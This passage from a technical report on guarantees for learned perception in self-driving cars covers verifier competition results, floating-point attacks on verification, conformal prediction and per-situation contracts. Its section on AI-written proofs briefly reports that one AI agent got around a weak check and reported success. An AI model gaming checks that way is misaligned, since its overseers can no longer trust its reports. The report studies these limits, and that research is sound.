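
Researchers now use 186 checks based on these properties as a standard test. In 2026, three verifiers completed all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They confirmed that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. The verifier PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

ACAS Xu suits contracts unusually well because its inputs are physical quantities, so an input set can describe a real situation, such as another aircraft within a certain range of distances and angles. But the proofs cover only single pieces of advice, and whether following the advice keeps the aircraft apart depends on the whole feedback loop.

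An image network takes thousands of pixels as input. The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, many of which classify images. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It resolved 3,164 queries (94 percent), with 1,982 confirmations and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

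| Task | Parameters per network | Queries answered | Confirmed | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
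| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

The overall share depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Nearly a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 percent. SuperSimple, a basic verifier the organisers included as a baseline, answered 46 percent of all queries. But the designers of some image tasks removed the easy queries beforehand, so those results look worse than they would on ordinary pictures.

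The VGG-16 result slightly weakens the National Academies committee's judgement, based on tests with small images, that verification lags far behind current perception models. The 18 queries covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, but the network's design dates from 2014. Small networks can also be hard to verify. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet the winner answered only 62 percent of the queries about them, because their internal calculations are harder to bound. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* described a similar trade-off in 2023, when verifiers could handle either large networks or changes to many inputs, but not both.

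The traffic sign networks are the most relevant of these to driving, and no verifier confirmed robustness for any of the 45 queries about them. Each query allowed every pixel value to change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. These networks use mostly weights of +1 and −1 to save energy, which may make them unusually fragile, but a car maker might choose them for the energy savings.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labels 84 percent of test pictures correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent were both correctly labelled and robust to changes of 2 levels. Training for more robustness lowers accuracy. A similar network trained for changes of 8 levels labels 57 percent of pictures correctly, and the proofs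 cover 35 percent. The networks may still label a picture correctly when there is no proof, but a contract that relied on these proofs alone would offer no guarantee for at least a third of the pictures. In the braking example in the previous section, the system could miss only one pedestrian in 100,000.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers scored at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including one answer from the winner. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision transformer queries were true, while no other tool confirmed more than 123. ACT may use a better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The transformer task's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a false confirmation there would be hard to catch.

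### Small pixel changes and pedestrians

Local robustness means that a network gives the same answer for one picture and for similar pictures, whether or not that answer is right. If a detector overlooks the pedestrian in x*, a proof of robustness shows that it also overlooks the pedestrian in every nearly identical picture. A person's label for x* is the only link between the proof and the real world.

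The property that safety needs would read

for every picture x: if x shows a pedestrian in the lane, the detector reports one

A verifier can handle a condition on the network's output, but a pedestrian-detection requirement also needs a condition that identifies which inputs show a pedestrian. Learned components lack this specification because nobody can define "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

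Some of the competition's tasks are meant to be closer to real camera conditions. In one, the verifier must show that a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The movements include rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree and shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car driving at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a microsecond. The winner confirmed 93 of the 100 queries in this task. Another task uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector must keep reporting the same object in at least one place while the pixels change. This kind of output suits a braking system, but the inputs are still small variations on one picture.

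Proofs of robustness have other uses. They rule out attacks that stay within the permitted changes, and a counterexample reveals a specific weakness. If changing every pixel by 1 level can turn one traffic sign into another, engineers have good reason to distrust the network, even if it scores well on ordinary test pictures.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds the result of each operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1, as does single precision if the computer subtracts first.

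Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. They darkened a picture until the verifier only just confirmed that no permitted change to it would alter the network's label. They then used the verifier to find the permitted picture that came closest to changing the label, and randomly changed its pixel values by around 2 × 10⁻⁷, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the label changed. The result was a permitted picture with a different label, which the verifier had ruled out. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so they had to search separately for each one.

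Szász and colleagues then built networks designed to deceive verifiers. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the computer does its arithmetic by calculating sums like the one above. One version labelled 98.11 percent of test pictures correctly in double precision but only 0.11 percent in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, scored 0.11 percent when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at once, because the batch size changed the order of the additions. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested failed to expose at least two of the altered networks.

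These failures require an attacker, or a picture extremely close to changing its label. For a network from a trusted developer, engineers can demand a lead larger than any plausible rounding error. In the two-neuron example, the smallest lead is 0.5, so an error of a millionth would make no difference. The competition's organisers use a similar margin when they check counterexamples. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that confirmed the property.

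Engineers could also remove the cause of the problem. Szász and colleagues suggest a computer that always performs the same operations in the same order, and a verifier that matches its order and precision exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that avoid floating-point numbers. Either approach restricts the choice of hardware and software, but safety engineers are used to such restrictions.

### Pictures outside the verified set

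If a cloud covers the sun and every pixel darkens by 10 levels, the new picture is outside a set that allows each pixel to change by at most 2 levels. So is a picture taken after the pedestrian takes a step or it starts to rain. Even on an uneventful drive, a car will almost never record a picture inside one of the sets engineers verified in advance. The engineers have to assume that a network that is robust around its test pictures also works on the pictures between them, and the proofs don't support that assumption.

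The traffic sign networks show how much accuracy can fall on pictures unlike those in the test set. The developers trained the networks on German signs, and the largest one labelled 96 percent of German test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 88 percent on Belgian signs and 82 percent on Chinese signs, where its error rate was about five times the German one, even though the developers had removed the kinds of sign that don't exist in Germany. Proofs of robustness around German pictures would not have revealed this drop.

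Weather is harder to describe mathematically than a change in brightness. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and rain adds reflections and streaks, so limits on how much each pixel can change don't capture either well. The National Academies committee suggests training a generative model, a network that produces pictures, to imitate these effects. Engineers can then connect it to the network they want to check and verify the two as a single network.

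Several tasks in the 2026 competition work this way. In one, a generator produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier must show that a classifier still labels them correctly. Six tools answered all 72 queries, confirming 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. Another task comes from a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier must show that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, which engineers can use in further analysis. Nine tools answered all 60 queries, confirming 59.

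A third task resembles the detector contract in the braking example, which guaranteed a position error of at most 2 m. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that stand for everything else in the scene, and produces a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. In symbols, if g is the generator and e the estimator, the property is

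|e(g(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ δ for every distance d near d₀ and every z in a given range

where z stands for the four numbers. This property is about distance to an obstacle, so it is much closer to what a braking system needs than a statement about pixels. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 queries, but 12 of their answers were counterexamples. The pictures were at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the estimator was a by-product of training the generator rather than a detector from a car.

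The proof also covers only pictures that the generator can produce. To apply it to a road, engineers have to assume that every relevant camera image matches g(d, z) for some permitted z. No real image will match exactly, so the proof must also allow for small differences in the pixels. Four numbers also can't describe every street. If no training picture showed a trailer carrying a boat, the generator is unlikely to produce one, and the verifier will confirm the property without checking that case.

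### Proofs written by AI

Proofs are also becoming easier to produce because AI can do more of the work. Developers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and answered 3,108 queries without an incorrect result. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a similar change for ordinary software. Programming languages that support machine-checked proofs have existed for years, but few people could use them well, and AI agents are unexpectedly good at using them. An undated talk, *Provably Safe AI*, gave success rates of 27 percent for the language Lean, 44 percent for Rust and 82 percent for Dafny, and predicted that they would soon rise.

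Making proofs easier to produce could help most with closing the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. The program that runs a network is conventional software with a clear specification, since it must perform certain additions and multiplications in a certain order. AI agents could help prove that it does so and that its rounding errors stay below a stated limit. They could also make verifiers more trustworthy. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require that every confirmation come with a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

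Mathematical proofs do little to make up for the missing definition of a pedestrian. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software together with machine-checked proofs that it met its specification. The proofs ruled out whole classes of errors, but some defects survived. One program derived a cryptographic key with parts in the wrong order and still passed every check, and an encoder worked for only one of its possible settings. One agent also got around a weak check and reported success. People could recognise these defects and tighten the specification because cryptography has precise written standards, but no comparable standard exists for a pedestrian detector.

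Proofs that need less computation partly help with pictures outside the verified set. Engineers could verify robustness around millions of pictures instead of hundreds, allow larger changes, and use generators that produce rain, fog and darkness. In the formula by Li and colleagues from the first section, this strengthens Ĝ, the guarantee about the model, and makes assumption A easier to satisfy, because a wider set leaves out fewer real scenes. But somebody still has to show, using pictures taken on real roads, that the generator's rain is similar enough to real rain for the detector.

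## Statistical guarantees from test data

A mathematical proof has to hold for every input in a set, but any realistic pedestrian detector fails on some inputs. Engineers can instead accept occasional failures and use test data to bound how often they happen. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. Here δ is the maximum probability that the engineers draw an easy sample and so certify a detector whose error rate is above ε.

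Statistical guarantees avoid the need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, an obstacle that stops proofs, because people label the pedestrians in the test images. However, the guarantee applies only to future cases that resemble the test cases, and only on average across them.

### Error rates and sample sizes

Suppose a detector fails on a share ε of all cases. If the cases are independent, it gets through n of them without failing with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen no failures can therefore claim an error rate of at most ε if

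(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 percent requires 299 test cases without a failure. For 0.1 percent, it requires 2,995. This is the same 3/n limit that applies to failure-free testing in hours, with n counting cases instead.

A detector that fails during the test can still get a guarantee, but a weaker one. If it misses 50 of 10,000 pedestrians, the observed error rate is 0.5 percent, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of about 0.63 percent. Engineers often use simpler formulas, which can require far more data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several. To support an error rate of 0.1 percent, one common formula, Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 1.5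 million examples, 500 times as many as the exact calculation.

### Conformal prediction

In the braking example, the detector guaranteed a position error of at most 2 m. Conformal prediction can derive such a bound from data for any trained network. The usual version has four steps.

1. Engineers collect n pedestrians that the network did not see in training and measure their true positions. These are the calibration data.
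2. For each pedestrian they compute a score, here the distance between the reported and the true position.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. In use, the system draws a circle of radius q around each reported position. The circle is the prediction set.

The circle of radius q around the estimated position contains the pedestrian's true position with probability at least 1 − ε. With 999 calibration pedestrians and ε = 1 percent, q is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 m, the controller can rely on a position error of at most 1.8 m in 99 percent of cases.

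This follows from an argument about ranks. A new pedestrian's score joins the 999 old ones. If all orderings of the 1,000 scores are equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the new score has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest. Exchangeability holds, for example, when the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same conditions. The argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of its errors, so it also applies to a poor detector, which gets a larger circle.

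For a classifier, the prediction set is a list of labels. Long and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to set up a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, aiming for lists that contain the right label 90 percent of the time. The lists contained it 90.1 percent of the time and averaged 1.8 labels, which is short enough to be useful.

A circle around a reported position does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. To limit such misses, engineers can instead calibrate the detector's reporting threshold, lowering it until the detector finds the required share of pedestrians in the calibration data. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If reaching the required share means finding a pedestrian to whom the network gives no response at all, the threshold drops to zero and the detector reports pedestrians everywhere.

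### How rare an error the data can support

When ε is smaller than 1/(n + 1), conformal prediction requires the score of rank n + 1, but there are only n scores. By convention q is then infinite, so the circle covers the whole world. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) points out that this satisfies the coverage guarantee but has no practical use. A thousand calibration points can support a miss level of about one in a thousand, and one in a million takes about a million points. At the smallest ε that n points can support, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single badly labelled picture can determine it.

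Even with a million calibration points, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, and they have only one. The chance that their set yields a true miss rate above the target ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 37 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent takes about 3 million points, as in the sample-size formula above.

At moderate coverage levels, this problem is easy to fix. Long and colleagues repeated their image experiment with 1,000 randomly drawn calibration sets, and only 54.7 percent of the sets gave a true coverage of at least 90 percent. Choosing a slightly higher rank raised that share to 90.4 percent and lengthened the average list from 1.8 labels to 2.0. When errors must be rare, no higher rank is available, and only more data helps.

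Pasche and colleagues propose extrapolating instead. They use extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. The theory shows that, under mild conditions, the largest values of many quantities follow a common family of curves. Engineers can fit such a curve to the largest calibration scores and use it to estimate a finite q for a miss level that the data never reached. The guarantee then depends on the curve being right. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* gives exact coverage only if the confidence interval for the extrapolated value is correct, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of unlimited data.

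The method suits river levels, to which Pasche and colleagues applied it, better than it suits a detector, because a very large flood has much the same causes as a large one. A detector's position errors of 1 or 2 m may come from blurred outlines, while an error of 20 m may come from mistaking a reflection in a shop window for a person, and a curve fitted to the smaller errors would then contain no information about the larger one.

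### Averages and rare situations

Suppose a detector's guarantee holds in 80 percent of cases on rainy nights and in 99.4 percent of all other cases. If rainy nights make up 2 percent of the cases, the total is

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 99.4% ≈ 99%

The detector meets its guaranteed overall success rate of 99 percent. If the company then moves its cars to a rainier city in winter, and rainy nights become 30 percent of cases, the rate falls to about 94 percent. Failures are then more than six times as common, although the detector performs exactly as before in each kind of weather. A test that pooled all the cases would not have revealed this risk.

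Conformal prediction has this weakness because it uses the same q everywhere. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that a fixed size tends to be too small for hard cases and too large for easy ones. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups and may not hold if the data change.

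It can be hard to guess which changes in conditions will weaken a statistical guarantee. Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming that each would keep its speed and direction. Changing the city from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, with 90 percent of errors below 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. But when they calibrated the error bound on vehicles driving straight and tested it on vehicles that were turning, it covered only 66.9 percent of errors instead of the intended 90 percent. A contract that specified the city but not the manoeuvre would have omitted the condition that affected the guarantee.

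Finding 3-8 of the National Academies committee's 2025 report states that learned components do not yet meet safety-critical standards, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight and cannot guarantee the same performance in all conditions. The committee proposes the approach described earlier, a separate accuracy target for each scenario. To meet these targets, developers would collect training data for each scenario instead of assuming that training and test data share one fixed distribution.

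This remedy removes the need to predict how often each scenario, such as rain, will occur, an advantage the committee could have stressed more. A detector that achieves at least 99 percent in every scenario also achieves at least 99 percent in any mixture of them. The guarantee still depends on the list of scenarios being complete and on conditions within each scenario staying the same.

### Why no method can cover every input

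An ideal guarantee would ensure that, for each individual image, the circle contains the pedestrian with 99 percent probability. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out. If a method delivers such coverage for every possible distribution of data, and the inputs vary continuously, then its prediction sets have infinite expected size at almost every input.

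No finite sample contains the exact image that the camera will record next. Without further assumptions, the detector might behave very differently on that image than on all similar ones, and the data could never reveal it. A method that has to allow for this possibility everywhere therefore cannot rule out any behaviour on the next image.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, a miss rate of at most ε in every group that makes up at least a share s of the cases. A crude method is to lower the overall miss rate to ε × s, which keeps a group's rate within ε even if all the misses fall into that group. With this method, guaranteeing 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires 99.5 percent coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

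For the braking example, the requirements are prohibitive. The detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. To guarantee that limit for every group that makes up at least one in a thousand pedestrians, the detector would need an overall miss rate of at most one in 100 million, and the calibration data would have to include at least 100 million pedestrians.

The theorem rules out coverage for every conceivable group, but engineers can work within that limit in two ways. They can assume that similar inputs produce similar errors, which is the same kind of smoothness that the committee says learned components already depend on between their training examples. Or they can choose the groups that matter in advance, such as images taken on rainy nights, and collect enough data for each. They can therefore verify accuracy only for the scenarios they have listed, or under an assumption about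 the images in between.

### CUBICS and separate guarantees for each situation

*CUBICS*, which Benjamin Herd, Jessica Kelly and Mario Trapp published in August 2026, names the groups by giving each situation its own contract. A situation is one combination of values for the chosen context dimensions, so rain, wind and time of day with two values each give eight situations. The assumption is a set of probabilities that the car is in each situation, and the guarantee is an estimate of how often the component works correctly in that situation.

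The estimates come from subjective logic, a form of probability that records how much evidence stands behind a number. If the detector has found r people and missed m in some situation, then

belief = r / (r + m + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + m + 2)

The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50 percent. As cases accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate approaches the observed rate. When the car's situation is uncertain, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations. If the probability of rain is 80 percent, a miss adds 0.8 to the misses for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather. The method can also combine all the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs.

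In a simulation of 5,000 cases with known failure rates, the estimates for all eight situations approached the true values. Herd, Kelly and Trapp then trained YOLOv12, a current object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated images from American roads. They evaluated it on 10,000 images that weren't used in training and counted each labelled person as one case.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
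|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate looks very certain, but it hides the result for fog. Only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so leaving them out would change the rate by about 0.04 percentage points. *CUBICS* combines the separate estimates and gets the same 65.3 percent, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for the situations with little data.

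The 22 cases of fog at dawn already suggest that the detector performs worse there than in clear daylight, though the paper treats this condition mainly as a gap in the evidence that calls for more testing. If the cases were independent, a standard 95 percent interval for the detection rate would run from about 8 to 45 percent, well below the rate in clear daylight. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, since several of the people may come from the same few images.

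None of these rates comes close to what emergency braking needs, but they are not directly comparable with that requirement. The count includes people who are far away or mostly hidden, and Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that their method weights all misses equally.

They also name several limits of the approach. The number of situations multiplies with every new dimension. Ten dimensions with three values each make 59,049 situations, and showing an error rate below 1 percent in each would take 299 failure-free cases per situation, or almost 18 million in all. Showing a rate below one miss in 100,000 would take about 18 billion. Many situations will have very little data, so their estimates will depend on the starting assumption. In the test images, a truck appeared on a foggy night only once, and the detector missed it. The estimated detection rate of 33 percent for that situation comes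 mostly from the method's starting assumption of 50 percent.

*CUBICS* assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. But failures may cluster in conditions that the chosen dimensions don't distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. The rate may also drift over time, and the method never discounts old evidence. Errors in recognising the situation also distort the estimates. When the researchers moved some of the clear-day results into the foggy category, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. They evaluated only one component and left combining contracts across several components to future work.

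### The two-step proposal of 2023

*CUBICS* relies on people to divide up the operating domain. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* proposed in 2023 to let the network's own internal values do it. The proposal has two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, to find out how component errors affect it, and then analyse the learned component in detail. For both they aim at a guarantee of the form

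P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

According to the paper, a network is unlikely to reach such a guarantee alone, so engineers add a monitor. They record the network's internal values for many past inputs, group inputs with similar values, and enclose each group in a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for every value. The monitor accepts a new decision if its values fall into a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall into a box of mistakes. One guarantee limits the error rate inside each box, and another limits how often future inputs fall outside the boxes. The paper leaves combining the two guarantees to future work.

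As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 boxes and the overall confidence must be 95 percent. Each box then gets only a thousandth of the permitted 5 percent chance of a false guarantee. At that level, showing that the error rate in one box is below 1 percent takes 986 new examples without a failure, so all the boxes together need nearly a million. That is feasible, but each further tenfold reduction in the error rate requires about ten times as much data.

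Later work has developed parts of this plan. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how engineers can use boxes to prove that a network produces no unsafe output as long as its internal values stay inside the box. The monitor checks that condition during operation. Long and colleagues derive statistical guarantees with the same two probabilities as the 2023 formula, one for the error rate and one for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. But their guarantees concern how often a prediction set contains the truth, and they list the extension to planning and control as an open problem. *CUBICS* also provides a guarantee for one component but none yet for the system.

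### Repairs for changed conditions

All the guarantees so far assume that future cases will resemble the calibration data. Researchers have developed several methods for when they don't, but each replaces that assumption with another.

The most direct repair is to reweight the calibration data. If rainy nights rise from 2 to 30 percent of cases, each rainy calibration case counts 15 times as much, and every other case about 0.7 times. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this restores the promised coverage if the engineers know the weights and the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. They can estimate the weights for a few kinds of weather by counting cases, but for camera images in general they would have to estimate how much more or less likely each image has become. Reweighting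 also makes the calibration data less informative. If 20 of 1,000 calibration cases were rainy nights, the reweighted set is about as informative as 200 ordinary cases. Reweighting cannot correct for a new condition that is missing from the calibration data.

Another repair adjusts q during operation, raising it after errors and lowering it after successes. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes such methods as aiming to maintain coverage while conditions change. They need the correct answer soon after each prediction. The National Academies committee notes that a vehicle's true path is known within seconds, so these methods work for forecasting that path, but they work poorly when the detector never reports a pedestrian. They also control the error rate only over a long run of predictions, and they raise q only after an error has happened.

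Adjusting the margins can change the data. If a robot keeps a greater distance from others, they respond differently, and the old calibration scores no longer describe their behavior. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this change may invalidate its own guarantee, and adds a correction.

A more cautious fix is to choose a shift budget, a limit on how far future data may differ from the calibration data, and enlarge the prediction sets to match. In the version by Long and colleagues, every score may grow by up to η, and a share ρ of the cases may change in any way. Engineers then choose the score threshold for a coverage of 1 − ε + ρ on the calibration data and add η to it. For the turning vehicles, a budget of η = 5 m and ρ = 5 percent raised coverage from 66.9 to 96.9 percent, but the radius of the circle grew from about 20 m to 37 m.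 A planner that had to keep clear of such a circle around every vehicle would have little room to drive through a town.

Long and colleagues also tested the method on photographs with artificial noise. Without a repair, coverage fell from 87 percent at the mildest noise level to 50 percent at the worst. With a fixed budget, the method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels but lost it at higher ones. They had chosen the budget so that a related method would just reach its target at the mildest level, which engineers can't do before deployment.

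The budget is hardest to justify where safety requirements are strictest, because ρ has to be smaller than ε. With a target of 90 percent, up to a tenth of the cases could change arbitrarily, but a limit of one missed pedestrian in 100,000 would require engineers to know that fewer than one case in 100,000 will differ from the calibration data by more than η. Long and colleagues state that all of these methods require assumptions, and they regard estimating the budget from data as an unsolved problem.

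## Assumptions about the operating environment and how they fail

Every guarantee described so far depends on an assumption about the conditions of use, such as that the road is dry or that later images will resemble the test images. The chance that the assumption fails adds to the risk of an accident that the guarantee already allows, and for cars on public roads it can easily be the larger of the two. It is also harder to estimate, because engineers leave many assumptions vague or unstated.

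### What a failed assumption costs

Call the assumption A, and count it as failed in any hour during which it is false at some point. The probability of an accident in an hour of driving is then

P(failure) = P(failure given A) × P(A) + P(failure given not A) × P(not A)

No probability exceeds 1, so

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given A) + P(not A)

A contract limits the probability of failure only while its assumptions about the operating environment hold. Suppose a component is guaranteed to cause at most one accident in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) under those assumptions, and the assumptions fail in one hour out of 10,000. The contract doesn't rule out an accident in every hour when they fail, so the overall bound is about 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly a thousand times the guaranteed rate. Making the guarantee a hundred times stricter would lower the bound only to about 1.00001 × 10⁻⁴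 per hour.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every hour in which the assumption fails as an accident. In the braking example, the damp road violated the "dry road" assumption, but the car still stopped in time. The actual risk depends on how often a violation leads to an accident. The table shows the highest proportion of violations that can lead to accidents if the total accident rate is to stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the guaranteed rate.

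| The assumption fails once in | Bound on accidents per hour | Violations that may end in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10⁻² | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10 |
| 10 million hours | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | all of them |

For a learned detector, the figures in the last column have to come from tests in conditions that violate the assumption, which are the conditions developers had the least reason to record.

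Most guarantees also depend on several assumptions. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, and it is close to that sum if they fail rarely and independently. Twenty assumptions that each fail once in 100,000 hours can void a guarantee about once in 5,000 hours. The problem is worse in large systems, because any component's assumption that no other component's guarantee satisfies becomes an assumption of the whole system.

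Estimating P(not A) can be as hard as testing the guarantee. By the 3/n rule, showing that an assumption fails less than once in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a violation. Weather is an exception, because decades of records show how often it rains in a given city. Even then, an hourly average can mislead, because a storm wets every road in the city at once. A fleet of a thousand cars may go for weeks without a violation and then have a thousand in one evening.

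### Violated, vague and unstated assumptions

Engineers can estimate how often an assumption fails only if they have written it precisely enough to check. "Dry road" is precise enough for most purposes, but the detector's contract in the same example assumed "a clear view of the road", which is too vague. Two engineers looking at the same light mist could disagree about whether the guarantee applied, and would then get different values of P(not A) from the same recordings. Specifying "visibility of at least 200 m" would settle the disagreement, although the network may be sensitive to something other than visibility.

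An unstated assumption in effect enters the calculation with a failure rate of zero. The classifier that relied on snow to tell bears from dogs depended on such an assumption, but the problem is older than machine learning. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle horizontal speeds that only the new rocket reached.

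Graydon and Bate explain why such gaps are normal in contracts for reusable software. Developers write the contract before they know every system that will use the component, so they must partly guess which behaviour will matter to those systems and describe that. A component that briefly blocks all interrupts (signals that make a processor switch to an urgent task) may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and its developers may never think to mention the blocking.

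Precise assumptions can also make a contract hard to reuse. In one of Graydon and Bate's example contracts, a routine that reads a fuel sensor takes at most 1 millisecond, assuming a particular compiler with optimisation switched off, one model of processor running at 200 ± 4 megahertz, disabled caches and no interruptions. Anyone can check these conditions, but few other vehicles would meet them, so Graydon and Bate mark the contract "informative only" and expect each new user to measure the timing again. A contract for a pedestrian detector that specified the camera, its mounting height, the city and the season would have the same problem. Graydon and Bate also want developers to search each new system for violations of assumptions that nobody stated.

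Another way to make the assumption precise is to derive it from data. Experts usually write the operational design domain early in development. They can often give a range for a single quantity such as speed, but find it almost impossible to specify in advance how quantities depend on one another when weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to build the domain from recorded conditions instead. Around each recorded condition they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into

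α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A new condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. If x is one standard width from two records and far from all others, each of the two contributes about 0.61, and α(x) is about 0.85. If x is three widths from both, α(x) is about 0.02.

A computer can check this assumption, and the method shrinks the functions until every condition known to be unsuitable lies outside the domain. But the conformal calibration that sets the threshold only limits how often the method excludes a suitable condition. It doesn't limit how often the method accepts a dangerous one, which matters more for safety. The method also uses only recorded quantities. If the records contain rainfall and speed but nothing about police officers, the method can't distinguish a junction where an officer is directing traffic from one without an officer.

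### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions stated in 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on systems in which software controls physical equipment. Of these papers, 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about checks during operation. They searched each paper for guarantees and their conditions, using cues such as "assume", "provided that" and "subject to", and noted the expected result if a condition failed. They developed 14 labels for the assumptions, merging and splitting labels until the set covered every case. An assumption could have several labels, so the 423 assumptions received 637 labels in all.

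| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Mathematical form of the model | 35.5% |
| Match between the model and the real system | 14.3% |
| Simulators, risk maps and other fixed tools | 10.0% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |
| Environment and other road users or agents | 7.1% |
| Starting state | 6.0% |
| Properties of neural networks | about 4% |
| Physics, actuators, timing, faults and human behaviour | about 15% |

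Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, accounting for 27 percent of guarantee labels. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for claims about performance, even though safety would be expected to depend heavily on what a system can perceive. When researchers did state an assumption about a neural network, it usually concerned training or a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Most treated the network as another smooth function in the model, so if such a guarantee fails in use, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible.

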